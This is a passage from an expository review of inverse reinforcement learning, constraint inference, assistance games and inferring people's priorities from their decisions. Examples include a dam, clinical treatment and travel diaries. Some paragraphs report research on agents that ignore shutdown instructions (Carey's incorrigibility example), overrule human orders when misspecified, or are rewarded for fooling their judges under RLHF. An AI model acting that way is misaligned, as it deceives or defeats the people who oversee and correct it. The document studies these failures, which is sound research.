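Sometimes a designer's reward is right except that it omits a rule experts follow. Constraint inference tries to recover that rule from the experts' behaviour. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the usual task as finding the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward.

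Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the maximum entropy model. If *C* is the set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of a trajectory ξ that respects it is

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{\exp\{R(\xi)\}}{\sum_{\xi' \text{ respecting } C}\exp\{R(\xi')\}}$$

and any other trajectory has probability zero. Suppose the dam has four equally good release schedules for a typical day, and two of them open the gates suddenly. Without a rule, each schedule has a probability of 1/4. If the operator never opens the gates suddenly in ten days of records, a rule against it raises the probability of each day's schedule to 1/2 and makes the whole record 1,024 times as probable. The operator might be protecting people who fish from the riverbed, which the designer's reward ignores.

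As *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, the algorithm starts with no constraints and repeatedly adds the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. It cannot learn a rule that the expert broke even once, because adding that rule would give the demonstrations a probability of zero. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to environments where actions have uncertain results and also estimates how much risk the expert tolerates.

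In May 2026, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* extended constraint inference to experts who obey the same rules but want different things. The method sorts trajectories into groups, estimates each group's weights, and adds constraints that make the full set of demonstrations more probable. In its main example, two experts moved around a grid of 36 squares. One preferred grass, the other preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. From ten trajectories per expert, the method found the water squares and the general direction of each expert's preferences. It also wrongly marked some safe squares as forbidden because neither expert had visited them.

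On a 25-square grid, the method's average squared error for constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods. Allowing for experts with different goals explains little of this improvement. When the researchers made the method treat all the experts as one group, the error was 0.0267, compared with 0.0233 with two groups, and results varied between runs by much more than this difference. The method found 93.5% of the forbidden squares with one group and 95.5% with two.

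More varied demonstrations can help distinguish forbidden states from those that experts had no reason to visit. Because existing methods may need many demonstrations, *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that chooses which ones to request, and tests it on simulated vehicles and a real robot arm. At a dam, mistaking a habit for an absolute rule could be dangerous, because an operator who normally opens the gates slowly would open them quickly if the dam were about to overflow.

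### Sharing a reward that only the person knows

An expert who works efficiently may be a poor teacher. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore model the person and the agent as partners in a game. Both act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows its parameters, θ. The best pair of policies maximises

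$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

where *H* stands for the human and *R*, as a label on policies and actions, for the robot. Because the reward is the person's, a robot that sees someone making coffee learns to help them get coffee, not to want coffee itself. The person has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to learn.

In their example, a person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the most valuable two items the person can make are two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then conclude that the person prefers staples and make 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, their items are worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. An ordinary inverse method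 assumes that the person would never give up 0.02 to show the robot that they value the two items almost equally.

The researchers also tested teaching on a grid with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The simulated teacher visited several good areas instead of going straight to the best one and staying there. A robot that learned by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning did better after these lessons than after expert demonstrations. In a cooking example, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that the person may even wait, because picking up an ingredient could mislead the robot about the recipe.

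These games, also called *assistance games*, are hard to solve because the agent must plan while uncertain about the goal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled them up to building houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Their program uses a neural network to predict the person's actions and rewards, and searches through possible futures to choose its own actions. The table shows the results with a simulated person.

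| | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With a standard reinforcement learning assistant | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real people also needed fewer actions with the assistant's help, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It also learned from corrections. When a player removed a block from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the others.

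*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which the person's preferences can change every round, even in ways chosen to make the assistant's task hard. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy. For example, making one paperclip and one staple means something different when the person is teaching the robot than when the person is ignoring it.

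### Confidently wrong about the person

The main objection to the cooperative approach is that the agent's uncertainty protects people only if its model of them is good enough. In the earlier dam example, the operator's steady releases for boats looked inefficient to anyone counting only floods and shortages. An agent that considered only those two features would find no weights that justify the operator's orders, so it would overrule them.

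Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied this problem with simulated people who give orders. With a correct model, an agent that infers the person's reward does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes. But if its model lacks some features the person cares about, it disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. Irrelevant extra features are much less harmful, because they make the agent more obedient at first and do not stop it from eventually learning the right reward.

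Milli and colleagues also propose a check for missing features. The agent obeys the first few orders, ten in their experiment, and estimates the reward from each order separately. If the model has the right features, each estimate should almost always make the order it came from the best choice. If the estimates often fail to do this, the agent keeps obeying. The check improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise, but it cannot detect a missing feature if the model's wrong features happen to explain each order.

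More evidence may not correct the agent either. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which the agent has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. An agent with the error ignores an instruction to shut down, whatever it has learned about θ, because continuing looks better for every possible value of θ. In half of these cases the person loses 50 units, an average loss of 2.5 over all cases, while the most the person can gain is 2. Programming the agent to obey the shutdown instruction solves the problem in the simplest version, but not if the agent can avoid the states where the person can give the instruction.

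*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether people have a fixed reward function to find. An agent may be unsure which reward function a person has but still be certain that they have one. If the person's priorities depend on circumstances that the agent changes, even a correct estimate can become outdated.

### Comparisons and language models

A person who cannot demonstrate a task or write a reward for it may still be able to say which of two attempts is better. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, use the standard model of such comparisons, named after Bradley and Terry:

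$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \frac{\exp\{\eta J_1\}}{\exp\{\eta J_1\}+\exp\{\eta J_2\}}$$

*J*<sub>1</sub> and *J*<sub>2</sub> are the returns of the two attempts, and η controls how consistent the answers are. This is a softmax choice between two options. With η = 1 and equal weights on floods and shortages, someone comparing the dam's middle and low policies would prefer the middle one 82% of the time.

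The analyst can fit this model without transition probabilities, because the person judges finished attempts. Comparisons can also reveal preferences among options that an expert would never choose. In Cherukuri and Lala's theory, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives, and halving the error requires four times as many comparisons. The theory assumes that the compared pairs differ in enough ways to reveal every trade-off.

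Comparisons can even rule out some potential-based shaping. In the two-level lake example, someone comparing one day of releasing water from a low lake with one day of holding it would usually prefer releasing if they judged by the true reward, but holding if they judged by the shaped one. The comparison distinguishes the two rewards only if the person judges that day alone and ignores its later effects.

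In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce example replies, which is behavioural cloning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward to people's judgements of replies and then train the model to maximise it. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that RLHF can reward a model for fooling the people who judge it, and gives it little reason to ask what a user wants. They suggest training language models with assistance games instead, but their experiments were in Minecraft.

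Inferring a reward from example replies is easier in one respect than inferring one from a dam archive, because the transition probabilities are known exactly. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text. But a reward inferred from a trained model's replies is still ambiguous. Under the softmax model, the logarithm of the trained model's probabilities is always a reward that fits, even though a phrase may be probable only because it was common in the training text. Developers who kept the reward they used in training can compare it with the inferred one.

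## Can it help people clarify their own priorities?

A water authority could also use inferred weights without training an agent. It could show the dam's operator the trade-off that past releases imply and ask whether the operator agrees. The operator might endorse the trade-off, explain it by something the analyst left out, or decide to change it. This is attractive because experts often cannot state the trade-offs they make every day, but a record of their decisions may already exist.

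*Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021) describes this aim in medicine. Clinicians give patients vasopressors to raise blood pressure, but too high a dose can cause shock. If clinicians could see how they have been balancing the benefit against the risk, they could check whether their behaviour matches their intended goals. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) make the related argument that improving how people decide first requires describing how they decide now and how this differs from an ideal.

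### From weights to trade-offs

Weights depend on the units of the features, so raw weights can mislead the people whose priorities they describe. Suppose an analyst measures flooding in hours that the town square is under water and shortage in millions of cubic metres, and finds weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the analyst measures flooding in days instead and rescales the weights to add up to 1, they become 0.99 and 0.01. An operator might accept the first pair and object to the second, although both describe the same releases.

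The ratio of the weights gives a statement that does not have this problem:

$$\text{shortage accepted to avoid one unit of flooding} = \frac{w_{\text{flood}}}{w_{\text{shortage}}}$$

In both cases, the operator would accept a shortage of up to 4 million cubic metres to spare the square one hour of flooding.

Putting every feature on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make the weights comparable either. In *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) simulated doctors who balance tumour volume, which can reach 50, against side effects, which can reach 15. They describe a doctor with a weight of 0.7 on tumour volume and 0.3 on side effects as treating more aggressively. If both scales start at zero, these weights come to 0.014 per unit of tumour volume and 0.02 per unit of side effects, so this doctor gives more weight to a unit of side effects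 than to a unit of tumour volume.

Comparing the effects of an actual treatment is clearer. In the simulation, one treatment immediately reduces tumour volume by 2.5 units and adds 0.5 units of side effects. With this doctor's weights, the benefit is 2.5 × 0.014 = 0.035 and the harm is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so the benefit is 3.5 times the harm. If we swap the weights, the benefit is about 7.1 times the harm.

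The dam operator's decisions usually change the chance of a flood, so the statement should include that chance. At a rate of 4 million cubic metres of shortage per hour of flooding, the operator should be willing to accept a guaranteed shortage of 2 million cubic metres to make a ten-hour flood 5 percentage points less likely. The operator can compare this trade with a decision made on a real morning. The analyst should also give a range, because the archive may be consistent with any rate from 2 to 7 million.

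A concrete statement of priorities can reveal that the features are wrong. In a weighted sum that counts hours of flooding, one 100-hour flood is as bad as 100 one-hour floods. An operator who finds this absurd needs a different flood feature, because adjusting the weight will not help. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* uses a generalised additive model, which is more flexible because it replaces each weight with a curve. For a dam, the curve could penalise small shortages lightly and large ones heavily.

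### Asking people directly

Decision analysts usually learn about people's preferences by asking them questions, a process called *preference elicitation*. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis treat inverse reinforcement learning as the same statistical problem, with recorded decisions as the evidence. If the answers and the recorded decisions are independent given the weights, the analyst can combine them with Bayes' rule:

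$$P(w \mid \text{decisions}, \text{answers}) \propto P(\text{answers} \mid w)\,P(\text{decisions} \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Suppose the archive suggests that an hour of flooding is as bad as a shortage of 1, 2 or 4 million cubic metres, with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The analyst asks whether the operator would accept a shortage of 3 million to prevent one hour of flooding, and the operator says yes. Under a softmax model with σ equal to 1 million cubic metres, the chance of this answer is 12%, 27% or 73%, depending on which figure is true. The answer therefore raises the probability of the 4 million figure from 30% to 58%.

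Recorded decisions had real consequences, but they cover only the situations that occurred. An analyst can ask people about other situations, such as a drought that has never happened, although their answers will be hypothetical. The analyst can also use the recorded decisions to find out which trade-offs are still uncertain and ask about those. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis left the choice of questions to later work.

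People may find questions about their priorities hard to answer. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), participants chose between pairs of patients who needed a kidney, then judged how well five strategies described their own decisions. Most preferred giving weights to the patients' features, but they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. Many also confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as a policy. The researchers learned more from the reasons participants gave for individual decisions than from what they said about the strategies.

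This confusion is a problem for the combined formula, which assumes that the decisions and the answers come from the same weights. If the releases imply 2 million cubic metres per hour and the operator's answers imply 6 million, combining them could produce about 4 million, which describes neither what the operator does nor what the operator believes is right. Estimating the two separately first is better because the operator needs to see any disagreement between them.

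Another approach is policy capturing, in which people judge a series of made-up cases. As *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* explains, researchers then use regression to estimate how much each piece of information affects the judgements. They can vary the lake level and the inflow separately, even if the two always rise together in the archive. But the weights describe how people use information, which is not the same as what they want. *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* found that Irish general practitioners relied more on biomedical signs when judging the severity of a patient's back pain, and more on motivation and self-esteem when judging the risk of future disability. This shows what the doctors think predicts disability, but not how they would trade one patient's interests against another's.

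### Clinicians' decisions

Bica and colleagues designed their method to make the reasons for a treatment readable. It starts by learning from patient records what would probably happen next under each possible treatment, given everything recorded about the patient so far. The predicted outcomes then become the features of the reward:

$$R(h,a) = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[Y_i(a) \mid h\right]$$

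Here *h* is the patient's history, and *Y<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is what measurement *i* would be at the next step after treatment *a*. The predictions have to account for sicker patients getting more treatment, or the treatment will seem to make people ill. This correction works only if the records include everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome. The method then finds the weights by matching feature expectations, as Abbeel and Ng did.

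In the simulation, where the true weights were known, Bica and colleagues' method recovered them more reliably than the other methods they tried. A version that ignored the patient's history failed. The team then applied the method to 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics. Lowering the patient's temperature had the largest weight, followed by the white blood cell count. The resulting policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, compared with 77.5% for the best alternative.

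Bica and colleagues note that these weights fit medical guidelines, because a fever and a high white cell count can be signs of a serious infection. But a doctor who saw the weights might object that the goal is to cure the infection, and that temperature is only a way of tracking it. The researchers explain the prescriptions differently, saying that leaving a serious infection untreated is often riskier than giving antibiotics unnecessarily. A weight on temperature doesn't show how doctors balance those two risks. Bica and colleagues use the weights to describe how doctors effectively behave, without assuming that doctors reason this way.

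Jarrett and colleagues reverse the usual approach by assuming that an investigator can specify reasonable goals and inferring how the decision-maker departs from them. In a simulated clinic, the penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times the reward for a correct one. Two simulated doctors diagnosed disease after two positive tests, when three would have been better. One overestimated how much the tests revealed, while the other read the tests correctly but required too little evidence.

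Standard inverse reinforcement learning gave these doctors almost the same cost ratio, 2.7 and 2.6, as if both cared too little about mistakes. Jarrett and colleagues' method distinguished them. The difference matters for feedback because the first doctor needs accurate information about the tests rather than advice to take mistakes more seriously.

They also studied decisions about whether to order brain scans for 1,737 patients in a dementia study. Their measure of optimism is zero when clinicians' expectations are neutral. It was 0.26 for all patients together, but only 0.002 for those with a genetic risk factor and 0.0004 for those over 75. Jarrett and colleagues say this fits medical knowledge about who is at risk. However, they assumed the same goals for every patient, with a cost of 1 for each scan and a reward of 2.5 for becoming more than 90% certain. If clinicians care more about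 certainty when a patient is older, that priority could appear as a difference in optimism.

### Travellers' days

A neural-network reward has no short list of weights that people can read. In *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to make such a model readable. They used a version of AIRL to learn a reward and a policy from one day of activity by 21,936 people in Singapore. For each quarter of an hour, the data showed whether a person was at home, at work, at school, travelling or doing something else.

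To explain the policy, they trained a simple softmax model with readable coefficients to imitate the neural network's choice probabilities. It predicted 77.5% of the quarter-hours correctly, compared with 75.0% when they trained it directly on the survey and 80.4% for the full network. The simple model is therefore a reasonable summary of behaviour, but its coefficients are not priorities, because the researchers derived them from the policy, not the reward. For example, a large coefficient for staying at work when already at work mostly reflects the length of working days.

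To explain the reward, Liang and colleagues added it up over each person's day. Students had the highest totals and homemakers the lowest. More than 70% of the people in the lowest quarter were women, compared with 20% in the highest quarter. They suggest that household duties may lack social recognition.

A simpler explanation is that the totals partly measure how predictable a day is. Liang and colleagues let the reward depend on the action, and such a reward may simply be the logarithm of the action's probability. If people set off somewhere in 3% of quarter-hours, the reward would be −3.5 for leaving and −0.03 for staying, even if they love travelling. This would explain why setting off had the lowest rewards and regular days had the highest totals.

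Comparing totals between groups is also risky because adding 0.1 to every reward a homemaker receives changes none of the predicted choices, but raises the total for the day's 96 steps by 9.6 before discounting. We therefore cannot conclude from the data that homemakers get less out of their days than students do. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that little research has explored whether such values match people's own perceptions.

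*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel models, recommends stating whether a model's output is a reward, a policy or something else. It also recommends starting with a reward that people can interpret and adding neural networks only to address a specific difficulty. It favors recursive choice models, which are closely related to Rust's model of bus engines, when the main aim is readable trade-offs.

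### Showing people what analysts inferred

No published study appears to have inferred working operators' priorities from their records, shown the operators the results and measured what changed. The findings about intensive-care doctors, dementia specialists and Singaporean travellers are analysts' conclusions, as are the weights for Lake Como. Harold Zurcher's choice among Rust's curves helped Rust interpret the estimates, but it is not evidence that Zurcher learned anything about his priorities.

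The closest evidence comes from psychologists who study judgement. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe *cognitive feedback*, which shows people the weights that best describe their own judgements. They report that it helps people learn complex tasks much better than telling them only the outcomes. But researchers also use the term for information about the task. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, for instance, uses it for the relationship between patients' symptoms and what later happens to them, and recommends testing such feedback with nurses. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning about the task. Also, unlike these tasks, weighing floods against shortages has no correct answer for the operator to learn.

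Feedback could still make an operator more consistent. Doherty and colleagues divide the variation in someone's judgements into a part that follows from the available information and an unsystematic part. An operator might agree with their average trade-off but be surprised by how much their trade-offs vary between similar mornings.

There is some evidence that people recognise their own inferred weights when they see options based on them. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), researchers inferred each participant's weights from comparisons, then presented 34 scenarios in which a lender had rejected a loan application and asked them to choose between two sets of changes that would have led to approval. One set kept the changes as small as possible without personal weights, and the other used the participant's own weights. Participants chose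 the personalised set 80.2% of the time. The weights therefore predicted new choices, but average weights might have done nearly as well. Participants also judged loan options, not a description of their values.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) reports experiments in which 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Participants compared two profiles of their preferences, each listing the five most positive and five most negative dimensions that a model had inferred. They also rated the models' predictions for a choice on which the models disagreed. Comparing two profiles is useful because people may agree with almost any plausible description of themselves.

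People may disagree with priorities inferred from their decisions. *Effects of a computerized feedback intervention on safety performance by junior doctors* reports interviews with 19 doctors, 11 of whom had received feedback on their recorded actions through a dashboard. The doctors said the dashboard made them reflect on their behaviour and responsibilities, but they doubted the data, because junior doctors have limited independence and their recorded actions do not always reflect their own decisions. The dashboard did not show inferred priorities, but the same objection would apply to priorities inferred from those actions.

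A water authority could test the proposal by asking several operators to state their trade-offs, then showing each operator the trade-off inferred from their own decisions and one inferred from a colleague's. If operators could not tell which was theirs, their agreement with the inferred trade-off would be weak evidence that it reflected their priorities. The authority could then ask them to manage a simulated lake and compare their water releases with those of operators who had received no feedback.

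### Rules, habits and missing reasons

A rule can look like a strong preference. Suppose regulations force the operator to release water on 40% of high-lake mornings, and the operator chooses to release on two-thirds of the others. The overall release rate is 80%, so an analyst who ignores the rule will infer that releasing is worth log 4, or 1.386, more than holding. On the mornings when the operator has a choice, the difference is only log 2, or 0.693. The analyst can correct this by leaving out forced decisions, which requires records of rules and instructions. Informal pressure, such as a phone call from the mayor, is harder to identify unless someone asks the operator.

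Habits are harder to separate from preferences. Jarrett and colleagues' model includes a default policy, π̃, which the decision-maker follows unless the stakes justify departing from it:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \tilde{\pi}(a)\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}$$

With σ at 1 and an even split as the default, an operator who releases on 80% of mornings values releasing 1.386 more than holding. If the default is to release 80% of the time, the operator has no preference. If the default is 90%, the operator prefers holding by 0.81. All three accounts fit the record equally well, so the analyst needs other evidence of the default, such as the operator's choices on an unfamiliar simulated lake. In their tests, Jarrett and colleagues assumed that all actions were equally likely by default.

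The choice of features also limits what an analyst can discover. If the list contains only floods and shortages, the result will always be a trade-off between the two, even for an operator who keeps releases steady for boats. Showing the operator the result can partly fix this. In the kidney study, people explained particular decisions better than they described their general strategy, so the analyst could pick out the mornings that the weights predict worst and ask what happened. The answer wouldn't be proof, since people can invent reasons afterwards. But if the operator mentions boats, the analyst can add steadiness to the features and check whether it improves predictions for years left out of the analysis.

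### Past practice and future policy

Even an accurate description of past decisions can do harm if people treat it as what they ought to want. If the farms have gone short of water for decades because nobody asked the farmers, the inferred weights will give farm water a low value. A report that calls these weights "the valley's priorities" would make the neglect look like a considered choice. Economists face a similar problem when they use estimated preferences to judge whether a new policy would make people better off, a use that Rawat and Rust describe. Such judgments are reasonable only to the extent that people's choices reflect what is good for them.

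The operator's endorsement does not settle which trade-off to choose either, because the town and the farmers are also affected and may want a different one. They have as much reason as the operator to see the inferred trade-off, which may be useful to them mainly as a specific proposal they can dispute.

An authority can reduce the risk of entrenching past practice by presenting the result as a description of the record ("Your releases between 1990 and 2010 imply that an hour of flooding was worth 4 million cubic metres of water") rather than as a statement of what people believe ("you value an hour of flooding at 4 million cubic metres"). It can also show what other release policies would achieve, so that an operator who has always kept the lake at a middle level can decide whether a lower lake would now be worth the loss to the farms. It would help to ask everyone for their own view before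 showing them the inferred figure, since a precise number from an archive can easily become the starting point for every later answer.
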